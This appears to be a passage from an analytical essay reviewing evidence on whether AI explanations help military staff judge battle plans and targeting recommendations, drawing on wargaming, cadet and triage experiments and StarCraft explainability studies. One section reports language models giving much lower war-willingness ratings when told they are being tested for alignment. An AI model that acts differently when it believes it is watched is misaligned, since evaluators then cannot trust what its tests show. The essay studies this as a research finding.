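An explanation can repeat the planner's mistake if both use the same simulator. In the river example, the simulator assumes the enemy reserve needs 90 minutes to reach the northern bridge. Suppose the enemy has since paved a farm track along the reserve's route, and the journey now takes 50 minutes. The planner still recommends the northern crossing. If the northern plan fails in a rerun with the reserve closer, the software will report the 90-minute journey as the reason for its recommendation.

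The explanation has perfect fidelity, and new simulation runs would confirm it, but the recommendation is wrong. AXIS would have the same weakness, because Gyevnár and colleagues assume that its simulator approximates the environment and the behaviour of everyone in it.

Even so, the explanation could help the commander because it includes something people can check. An officer with a recent photograph of the track would see the error at once. Faults are much harder to find when the simulator omits something. If it contains no debris or traffic jams, nobody can vary them in a rerun, and they won't appear in any explanation. Testing the plan in a separately built simulator may expose the gap, as Singh's physics model did for the walking policies. But simulators based on the same maps and doctrine could produce the same wrong result.

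### Who chooses what the commander sees

Someone also has to choose which runs and alternatives to show. In the original river example, 40 of the 200 pairs succeeded only in the north and 20 only in the south, so a designer could pick a genuine replay to support either plan. A designer could also make the software's recommendation look better by comparing it with a poor alternative that no officer would have chosen. Huang and colleagues rank plans by success rate minus penalties for losses and for departing from the planned route, so different weights could also change which plan ranks first.

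Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, cites the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the umpire the dominant player in a wargame because whoever decides the results of moves controls what everyone else sees. A vendor or staff officer who selects the replays has similar control. It would be fairer to let the commander name the rival plan and the enemy action to test. The software could then pick replays at random from each kind of outcome, including defeats of the recommended plan, and show how often each outcome occurred.

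Replays may also persuade people more than they should, because they show one battle in vivid detail while the others appear only as a percentage. The AlphaDogfight finals had drawn more than 440,000 views on YouTube when DeMay and colleagues described them in 2022. The footage showed which aircraft won, but not that one pilot had perfect information about the other. Epstein quotes a professional working group that described the opposite of a valid wargame as one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker". Experiments would be needed to establish whether replays have this effect on military staff.

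### Testing combat models and simulated enemies

Analysts have to compare a combat model's predictions with real events to validate it, but CSET points out that data about combat and war are limited. Each battle also happens only once. If a brigade crosses successfully, that is only weak evidence that the true success rate was 65 per cent rather than 35, because a success is less than twice as likely at the higher rate. Analysts can learn more by checking parts of the model separately, such as travel times and breakdowns, although people's decisions remain the hardest to check.

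Language models can simulate those decisions inexpensively, but their behaviour can depend heavily on the wording of their instructions. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each scenario listed five factors, such as the probability of success and the number of civilian victims, as either low or high. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" reduced the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and ratings fell for all 20 models. The probability of success had the largest effect on ratings for 17 models without the added sentence, while the number of civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models with it.

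If the instructions for a simulated enemy hint at a test, that enemy may therefore be too cautious, and an aggressive plan may look safer than it is. This is an inference, because the models gave one number in a bare scenario and did not simulate combat. The effect also varied by model. The added sentence cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's average rating by about 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's by about 27, almost to zero. Before relying on a simulated enemy, staff should reword its instructions, try a different model and check whether the same plan still wins.

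Language models can also act as umpires, and Epstein measured how consistently they do so. His test used 378 player actions from nine scripted games about an AI security incident. For each action, a model set the number that a die roll had to reach, and Epstein kept the rolls fixed. On a second run, 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes changed when models set that number freely, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they adjusted a number from a rulebook. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and it did not test whether the rulings were right.

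This instability could undermine an explanation even when the overall score barely changes. A panel of four AI umpires changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the number of successes changed by only 8. Suppose a similar umpire judged the river crossing, and each outcome had a 15 per cent chance of changing on a second run. North might well still lead, but about 11 of the 40 pairs in which only north succeeded would no longer show that result. An explanation based on one of those 40 pairs could therefore fail on the second run. Epstein recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which would give a commander some warning.

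### Are human wargames any better?

Defenders of these tools can reply, with good evidence, that human wargames have many of the same faults. In *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine*, Gentile, Jackson and colleagues (2023) compared the Russian army that invaded Ukraine with the one in their games about the Baltic states. The real army was less well trained and equipped than expected, had supply problems from very early on and did not follow its own planning principles. Part of the difference was deliberate, because the wargamers assumed that Moscow would prepare more seriously for a war against NATO. Gentile and colleagues recommend that wargamers clearly explain the reasons for such assumptions.

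Modern War Institute's *Wargaming a Long War* (2022) describes a game whose players correctly foresaw that Russia's offensive would stall well short of its goals. They also concluded that Ukraine lacked the strength to go on the offensive, but Ukraine recaptured large areas around Kharkiv and Kherson that autumn.

Rejecting a simulator for faults that the staff's own wargame shares would therefore be unfair. The human game is worse in one respect, because a staff usually has time to play each plan only once, and a single result may be mostly luck. But human players don't search through thousands of plans for one that exploits a gap in the rules. The officer playing the enemy can also refuse to make a foolish move and explain why, which a fixed enemy model can't do.

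Software can retest a questioned assumption faster than a staff can. If an intelligence officer doubts that the reserve will move south, a staff may need hours to replay the battle with the reserve staying where it is. Software with the speed DARPA claims for SCEPTER could rerun the battle hundreds of times in those hours. The officer still has to know which assumption to question, so the software should list the main ones beside its result.

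## Do explanations improve judgement of single recommendations, such as a target?

Single recommendations are easier to test than battle plans, but there is still little direct evidence on whether explanations help soldiers judge them. Of the four experiments closest to military use, one suggests that explanations make military personnel more willing to accept a machine's advice, and another found a weak effect on trust. The other two, the only ones that clearly mixed right and wrong advice, did not test explanations. Civilian experiments provide some of the missing evidence, and their average result is discouraging.

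### A replica of a targeting system

The largest of the four, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. The same researchers describe the basic design on a University of Haifa project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Participants assess intelligence about a target in a simulated scenario, and the intelligence comes from either an AI system or human analysts. If the scenarios are otherwise identical, any difference in the decisions must come from the source.

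Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that explanations reduced the aversion to the software. It adds that they encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the advice. Neither account gives approval rates, so the size of the gap is unclear.

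This is good evidence of algorithm aversion but much weaker evidence that explanations improve judgement, because neither account mentions any recommendations that were wrong. Suppose officers approve 60 of 100 strikes when an analyst recommends them but only 45 when software does, and added detail raises the 45 to 60. The gap would close whether the 15 extra approvals were all valid targets or included five family homes.

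The same problem affects the finding of no automation bias. Comparing the software with an analyst shows which one officers follow more readily, but they may be following both too often.

Preferring the analyst may also be partly reasonable. A commander can ask an analyst how he knows that a building is a headquarters, and can hold him responsible for the answer. The commander can do neither with software that displays only a conclusion. Detailed information reduces this difference, which would explain why the gap closed.

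According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the added detail was three points of source data for each strike, shown in the second experiment. If nobody in the first experiment saw such data, the estimated effect of the detail comes from comparing two separate experiments. This is weaker evidence than randomly assigning people within one experiment to see the detail or not, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

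Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. His broader complaint, that legal and ethical writers often assume automation bias without testing for it, is fair. But an experiment can hardly reproduce the workload described in press reports from Gaza, where officers allegedly approved targets within seconds. People who reject a machine's advice in a survey may behave differently when they are reviewing their hundredth target of a shift.

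### Cadets, aircraft and an unreliable adviser

An experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point did mix right and wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Each person judged whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

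After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experimenters varied three things about the recommendation:

- its source, an AI system or a human analyst;
- the stated confidence, meaning whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested and trained;
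- whether it was correct.

On average, people received no recommendation in a ninth of the rounds. The experiment did not test explanations, because no adviser gave a reason such as "the wings are tapered". It shows how people respond to advice that comes with a statement about its reliability.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The paper's text gives switching rates of 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but its summary tables give 14 and 23 per cent. The ratio is similar in both versions, so it is more reliable than either pair of figures. By the text's figures, the cadets switched about as often when the adviser was an AI system (6.5 per cent) as when it was a person (6.1 per cent). Stated confidence made more difference. They switched in 8.5 per cent of high-confidence rounds and 4.6 per cent of low-confidence ones. The public switched at almost the same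 rate at both levels.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to stated confidence as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It might be in the field, where a thoroughly tested system should make fewer mistakes. But correctness was random in this experiment, so the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and their response was sensible. Still, it means that a false assurance of reliability would have influenced them as much as a true one.

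The researchers counted errors only in the easier rounds, where a person could confirm the right answer by looking, and only when the advice came from the AI system.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

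The middle row is the more reliable result, but it understates how often people followed wrong advice because the total includes rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice score, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and the cadets 8.3 per cent. These figures also leave out people whose own wrong answer matched the machine's, because they had no reason to switch.

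Both groups probably rejected correct advice less often than the bottom row suggests, which is nearly half the time. According to the paper, the analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the table appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed. With 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 524 easier rounds with advice, and the table has 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly and then heard the AI confirm it would have no reason to switch, but would count as averse to algorithms. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, so this may account for most of the 229 cases.

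It is also unclear why the cadets did better. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, so some of the cadets' caution may come from the date rather than from military education. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people's understanding of AI had changed little. But ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and by 2025 many students had seen a fluent chatbot make mistakes.

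Differences in skill may also explain why the cadets made fewer errors than the public. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The cadets' error rate was still lower after a statistical adjustment for practice scores and knowledge of AI, which supports the military explanation. However, we can't tell from this result which part of their education helped, if any did.

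### When soldiers ignore the machine

People can benefit from an explanation only if the machine's output affects their decision. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, published by the Australian Army Research Centre, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and others put 81 trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The machine's output apparently did not affect the trainees' decisions in this situation.

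Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin holding a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. The trainees aimed with a mouse and clicked to shoot, and their orders allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of a computer-vision system, and some of the labels were wrong. The other clips had no labels.

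The labels, right or wrong, had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees trusted what they saw for themselves. This challenges both the optimists who expect such systems to save civilians and the pessimists who expect soldiers to obey them blindly, because both assume that soldiers will pay attention to the output.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. It included 972 decisions, or 324 for each kind of label if the three were equally common. If trainees made the correct decision about 80 per cent of the time, the margin of error on the difference between two kinds of label would be roughly 6 percentage points. An effect of 3 or 4 points could easily have gone unnoticed, and an effect of that size could mean many deaths in a real war.

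The result also applies only where the person can see the evidence. A gunner watching a man raise a rifle doesn't need a label that reads "rifle". An analyst looking at a radar track, or at a building singled out because of its occupants' phone records, has much less evidence to judge and may rely heavily on the software. Explanations matter most in those cases, and an experiment with clear video cannot show how well they work there.

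### Trust that follows agreement

Medical triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, is one of the few settings in which researchers with military funding have varied the explanation itself. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, ran a pilot study with 263 civilians without medical or triage training. Participants evaluated an AI system's triage decisions, which either matched or differed from their own. One group saw the system's explanation by default, another had to press a button to see it, and a third received none.

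Participants clearly trusted the system more when it made the same choice as they did, with the odds of a higher trust rating 87 per cent greater. Without an explanation, the odds were 36 per cent lower, but the evidence for this was weak, because chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten if explanations had no effect. Explanations raised trust most among people who already agreed with the system, and Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

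If analysts also give more credit to explanations that match their own view of a target, explanations would prevent fewer mistakes. Suppose an analyst and the software both mistake a school bus for a troop carrier. The explanation gives the reasons she already had, so she becomes more confident. If the software is right and she is wrong, she most needs the explanation but may give it little credit.

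The study could not test whether people trusted the right decisions, because it was part of In the Moment, a DARPA programme about decisions that have no right answer and on which trusted experts disagree. Higher trust may be useful to a developer who wants people to delegate such decisions to a machine, but it isn't evidence that the machine's decisions are better. The participants' lack of training is another limitation, since an experienced medic would be better at recognising a bad reason.

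### Evidence from civilian work

Civilian researchers have compared advice with and without explanations many times, usually in tasks with a known answer. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled such experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people given the advice without explanations, so the benefit seems to have come from the advice.

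Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) reached a similar conclusion from a larger collection of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision, as targeting does. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference.

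An average effect of zero can result from gains and losses that cancel out. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's answer when it was right, but also when it was wrong.

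Explanations can also help, and whether they do seems to depend mainly on how easily a person can check them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people in total worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. When the maze was hard, people followed wrong advice less often if they were shown the proposed path. Checking whether a path crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze, but an explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem is to solve doesn't save any effort.

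A good explanation of a target would therefore be easy to check, like a path drawn through a maze. An analyst who is told "This is a launcher because of the four tubes at the rear" can look at that part of the image and check for the tubes. If she is told "This is a launcher because it resembles known launchers", she has nothing to inspect. Analysts can only partly check many military recommendations. For example, an analyst can open an intercept but may be unable to tell who was really speaking.

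How a system presents its advice may matter as much as the reasons it gives. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the best designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Participants in the West Point study had to commit to an answer before they saw the machine's, which is a simple way to encourage independent judgement. But all of them did this, so the study can't show how much it helped.

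### Why so few studies test explanations with people

Most research on explainable AI never tests explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues found 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which only 128, or 0.7 per cent, reported some form of study with people. Their search relied on keywords, so it may have missed some studies, and many of the papers are about mathematical methods that nobody would test on users directly. Even if the true share were five times higher, the great majority of techniques would have no evidence that they improve anyone's understanding.

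One reason is probably the number of participants required. Suppose an explanation cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50 to 40 per cent. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this, a study needs about 385 decisions about wrong advice in each of two groups. If the system is right 80 per cent of the time, only a fifth of decisions involve wrong advice, so each group has to make about 1,900 decisions. At 12 decisions per person, as in the Australian study, that takes roughly 320 people across both groups, about four times as many as that study had.

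Researchers can save money by making the advice wrong more often, as at West Point, where it was wrong about half the time. But Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People who keep seeing good advice apparently stop checking it. Experiments with an unreliable adviser may therefore underestimate how often staff would miss the rare mistakes of a reliable one.

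### When more correct decisions cost more

Even a well-designed experiment can give a misleading answer if it counts only correct decisions, because accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one rarely do equal harm. Suppose a system recommends 100 targets, 80 of them right, and its explanation, like the persuasive one in the earlier example, makes users more willing to accept the right and wrong ones alike. The last row assumes that accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

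| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 56 | 72 |
| Right, rejected | 24 | 8 |
| Wrong, accepted | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 4 |
| **Correct responses** | **66** | **76** |
| **Total cost** | **24 + (5 × 10) = 74** | **8 + (5 × 16) = 88** |

The explanation prevents 16 rejections of right advice but causes 6 acceptances of wrong advice. Reporting only accuracy would show an improvement of 10 points and hide a rise of 14 in total harm. The explanation does more harm than good whenever a wrong acceptance is more than 16/6, or about 2.7, times as harmful as a wrong rejection.

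Rejecting all 100 recommendations would incur a penalty of 80. Without explanations, users incur a penalty of 74, so the system is worth having. With explanations, the penalty is 88, and users would do better to switch the system off. The explanations also make users worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations falls from 20 percentage points (70 and 50 per cent) to 10 (90 and 80 per cent).

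The result depends on the system's accuracy. If users accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as before but 95 of the 100 recommendations are right, the explanation lowers the error score from 41 to 29.5. The explanation helps only when accuracy is above about 88 per cent. A display that worked well in tests with clear images could therefore become harmful in a city where the same software makes more mistakes, even if its users behave the same way.

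How serious it is to reject a right recommendation, compared with accepting a wrong one, also varies between tasks. For a warning of an incoming missile, rejecting a right recommendation may be the worse mistake. If it is counted as five times as bad, the explanation in the table reduces the weighted total of errors from 130 to 56. An army could therefore reasonably want this explanation on a missile-warning screen but not in a cell that selects buildings to bomb.

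In practice, the harm an error causes depends on what the system recommends as well as on the task. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Under the table's scoring, that rejection would count as the less serious type of error. A fair test of an explanation should therefore score each decision by its consequences, such as a strike on civilians or a missed launcher, instead of applying a fixed penalty for wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

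## Do explanations help people judge a system that plans many steps ahead?

A plan is harder to judge than a target because nobody can check it against a photograph, and its effects often come late. If software recommends holding back a fuel convoy for a day to keep it out of artillery range, the decision may look prudent until the helicopters run out of fuel on the third day. The choices within a plan also depend on one another. An officer who checks one step at a time could approve sending the engineers to the northern bridge and the air-defence guns to the southern one, since each may be sensible on its own, and miss that together they leave the engineers exposed to air attack.

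A long plan also gives people more chances to be wrong. If an officer judges each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 20 steps of a plan correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. Even the outcome may not show whether the plan was good, because a bad plan can succeed through luck. Most experiments avoid these difficulties by asking people to choose between two short plans whose merits the experimenter can calculate.

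### Goals, reasoning and projected outcomes

Much of the US Army's research on this question uses a model of "agent transparency" that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. In this model, an agent is transparent if a person can tell what it is doing, why, and what will probably happen next. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes the model's three levels and several experiments on them.

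| Level | What the system displays | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, current state and planned actions | "Search the harbour with boat 2" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "Boat 2 is the fastest boat with a night camera" |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | "Arrival in 12 minutes, but fog may slow the boat" |

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested these levels on college students who directed unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent proposed a preferred plan and a backup, and the student chose one. Each student completed eight missions with only the basic plan, eight with the reasoning added, and eight with both the reasoning and uncertainty about the outcome. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made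 the preferred plan the wrong choice.

The students' performance and trust rose with each level, but their workload and response times did not. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a 2017 review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, Bhaskara reports that adding the reasoning raised acceptance of correct plans by 11 percentage points, to 87 per cent. Adding information about uncertainty raised it to 89 per cent, which was not a reliable gain. The 2018 paper reports that students were also best at rejecting wrong plans when they had all three levels.

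This is one of the better results in favour of explanations, partly because explanations can expose the kind of mistakes the agent made. A student who had read a message about the commander's intent could notice that the agent's reasons left it out. If neither the student nor the agent had received the message, the reasons would have looked complete.

In a replication with a slightly different screen, people again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to decide. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, also caution that displaying uncertainty may make people trust a system less and find it harder to use. Lower trust is not a problem if the plan really is uncertain.

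### A useful reason and a confusing detail

More information can also make people less careful. In two Army experiments, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while handling several other tasks, and an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group received only the recommendation. A second group also received a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", and a third received the reason and the age of the report, such as "1 hour".

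In the experiment where participants knew little about the alternative route, giving the reason reduced complacent acceptance and improved their choices. Adding the age of the report undid this benefit. People became about as complacent as those given no reason and reported more trust than those given only the reason. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, attribute this to the ambiguity of the extra detail, which also increased people's effort.

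Software should still show the age of its reports, since an analyst needs to know whether a source is out of date. But fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and the participants had little basis for deciding which. A line such as "fog here usually clears within two hours" might have made the age useful.

When participants in the other experiment had information about both routes, the reasons no longer helped overall. They seemed to harm the performance of people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency. Explanations may therefore help most when people have little other information.

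### Accepting good advice and missing bad advice

Later work has measured people's ability to accept right advice separately from their ability to reject wrong advice, which a single accuracy score combines. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two unmanned vehicles in each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. Software recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the students saw only how much weight the software gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In the other half, graphs also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's scores, including any adjustment for conditions such as rain.

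| | Weights only | Weights and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Only the change in the second row could easily be due to chance. Because the software was right three times out of four, these rates mean students chose the better vehicle in about 82.5 per cent of missions with the weights alone and 86.5 per cent with the calculations. In their 20 practice missions without advice, they chose correctly about 83 per cent of the time and took about 14 seconds per mission. The comparison is rough because practice came first, but it suggests that advice with the weights alone mostly saved time, while advice with the calculations also improved accuracy.

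This is a real benefit, and unlike the persuasive explanation in the earlier example, the graphs did not lead people to accept more errors. Disappointingly, the students also caught no more of the software's mistakes, although they could have found them by comparing the graph with the map. If the software had failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people don't always examine such information closely enough to check the advice.

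Telling students how confident the software was did not solve this problem. The software was right in 90 per cent of the missions it marked "highly confident" and 60 per cent of those it marked "somewhat confident", so the labels were accurate. The students' overall accuracy still did not improve, because they agreed with the software more often when its confidence was high. They rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice marked "somewhat confident" but only 64 per cent of the wrong advice marked "highly confident".

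Other experiments that Tatasciore and colleagues review had mixed results. In one from 2021, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from right advice. In one from 2023, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the experimenters had told them that the software was less reliable, but it did not prevent overreliance on software they believed to be highly reliable. The warning may have given people a reason to look at the explanation.

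All these tasks are also much simpler than planning an operation. In the 2024 experiment, a "plan" was a single vehicle, and a weighted sum determined the right choice. No choice affected the next mission, and students learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, which a commander may never learn.

### Explaining the situation instead of the advice

People might judge a plan better if they first understood the situation it was meant for. Srivastava and Feigh tested this in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) with 180 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed trajectory. Six charts showed features of the descent such as speed and heating, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous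 values. Participants then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their decision. The recommendation was right 60 per cent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions.

One group received no further help. A second first studied the task context, which covered the weather, satellite navigation and the probe's expected angle of entry. A third received a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, and a fourth received both the context and the explanation. The first group made the right final decision about 70 per cent of the time, and each of the other groups did so about 80 per cent of the time.

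The context and the explanation improved accuracy about equally, but people who received only the explanation deferred to the AI slightly more. Those who had seen the context were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI failed. That knowledge would help a staff that uses the same system for months recognize when to doubt its recommendations.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The results for the unaided and context-only groups came from earlier experiments, so some of the differences may be due to who took part. The explanations also made weak advice unusually easy for a careful reader to spot, because when the AI was wrong, its sentence cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its advice. A language model may instead argue as convincingly for a bad plan as for a good one.

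Australian defence research has also produced a positive result, but with much less public detail. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explaining AI decisions*, people did better on a resource-allocation task, and trusted the AI planning agent more, when they received explanations of its decisions. The researchers designed the explanations for military commanders and based them on theories of how people understand complex situations. The university's summary does not include who the participants were, how much they improved, or whether they rejected more bad plans or just accepted more good ones. The Defence Science and Technology Group then supported a three-year project on maritime intelligence.

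### Predicting an agent in a strategy game

Strategy games come closer to the problem of delayed effects, because a purchase or attack can decide a battle several minutes later. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, announced in 2016, funded a series of experiments with these games at Oregon State University. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises them.

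In a game built for the first experiment, an agent controlled a tank and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants tried to predict 14 of its decisions, seeing each choice and its explanation only after they had guessed. At the end they described in writing how they thought the agent worked. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no explanation;
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent;
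- reward bars, which show how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each option;
- the map and the bars together.

Reward bars helped people predict the agent's choices more than saliency maps did. This makes sense, because knowing where an agent is directing its attention does not reveal what reward it expects there. However, success rates varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice. Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote descriptions that scored significantly higher than those of the group with none.

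Predicting an agent's actions is also different from judging them. A person could learn that the tank always attacks the weakest target, predict its attacks perfectly and still not know whether that is a good way to play.

To address this, the next experiments had people assess an agent in a game made with the StarCraft II editor. Two AI players bought units and resources at the end of each 30-second round, so an early investment could succeed or fail much later. The agent chose its purchases by searching a tree of possible futures, much as AlphaGo chose its moves. The tree is a complete record of how the agent chose, but it is far too large for a person to follow, so participants saw only a small part. This part included pictures of the positions the agent expected after each possible purchase.

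Twenty-two students who had played strategy games but had no expertise in AI took part in the comparison. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions, but half the students saw the tree of predicted futures and half saw only the value the agent gave to each immediate action. The students with the tree made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 in the other group. Ten of the 11 students with the tree made at least one such statement, compared with five of the 11 without it.

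These counts show that students used the tree more, but most of the statements were observations or inferences, not discoveries of errors. Only nine reported a flaw or something confusing, compared with four in the other group. One student noticed that the agent had predicted the wrong number of enemy marines. That kind of discovery is promising because a student can make it by comparing the agent's forecast with what happened, without knowing the best plan.

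### An after-action review for AI

The Oregon researchers noticed that participants had to work out how to study the agent as well as understand it. They therefore adapted the US Army's after-action review so that one person could use it to assess a software agent, as Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. After an introduction to the game and the agent's objective, the assessor repeats four steps every few rounds.

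1. Before watching, the assessor writes down what should happen in the next rounds.
2. The assessor watches the rounds and describes what did happen.
3. The assessor suggests why it happened, and only then sees the agent's explanation.
4. The assessor decides what the agent should have done differently and, in one version, whether to let it make such decisions on the assessor's behalf.

The order matters because people commit themselves before the machine can influence them, as in the West Point experiment. Here they also have a prediction to compare with the agent's choice.

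The researchers then ran a larger comparison in which experienced strategy-game players looked for ten known flaws in the agent's reasoning. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. The group that followed it submitted an average of 13.2 problem reports per person, compared with 6.3 for the others. That group also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of its reports were correct.

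The last result matters because the procedure repeatedly asks what the agent should change, which could have encouraged people to report anything. Even so, people averaged 13.2 reports each with only ten flaws to find, so at least three reports per person, on average, were wrong or repeated a flaw already reported. Dodge and colleagues also did not test the steps separately, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from predicting first.

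This may be the most useful finding in the series for armies, because a familiar military routine made the same explanations considerably more effective. But the routine takes time, and the players were reviewing recorded games. A staff could use it to test a planning system before an operation or to study the system's mistakes afterwards, but probably not to approve a plan within ten minutes.

### Counterfactuals in StarCraft II

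Another contribution to DARPA's programme used counterfactuals in an after-action review. Charles River Analytics, an American research company, built a StarCraft II scenario in which either a person or an AI agent controls a squad of marines defending a base. In an example from XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, the user reads after a game that the agent would have gone to a location called A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the upper half of the screen.

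The software finds such statements with a causal model, a separate statistical model of how the agent's actions depend on facts that a person can understand. Engineers trained this model on several hundred games. The software then searches for a fact that, if changed, would change the predicted action. The developers report that the model was more than 99 per cent accurate on data not used in training.

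That figure measures how well the causal model matched the agent, not how well people understood either one. It may also overstate how accurately the counterfactuals reflect what the agent would do. Debrief tested each changed fact by rerunning the pilot program itself, whereas this software relies on its model of the agent. The model may be very accurate in ordinary games but wrong about an altered situation that seldom occurred in them.

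*Demonstration of an Explainable AI System Performing Human-Machine Teaming* (Moody, Druce and Niehaus, 2022) presents a playable version meant to help users decide which tasks to give the agent. The paper describes the design and example explanations but reports no experiment on whether people delegated more wisely. Such evidence is also missing for AXIS, whose simulated explanations were judged only by a language model.

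### Officers and surprising plans

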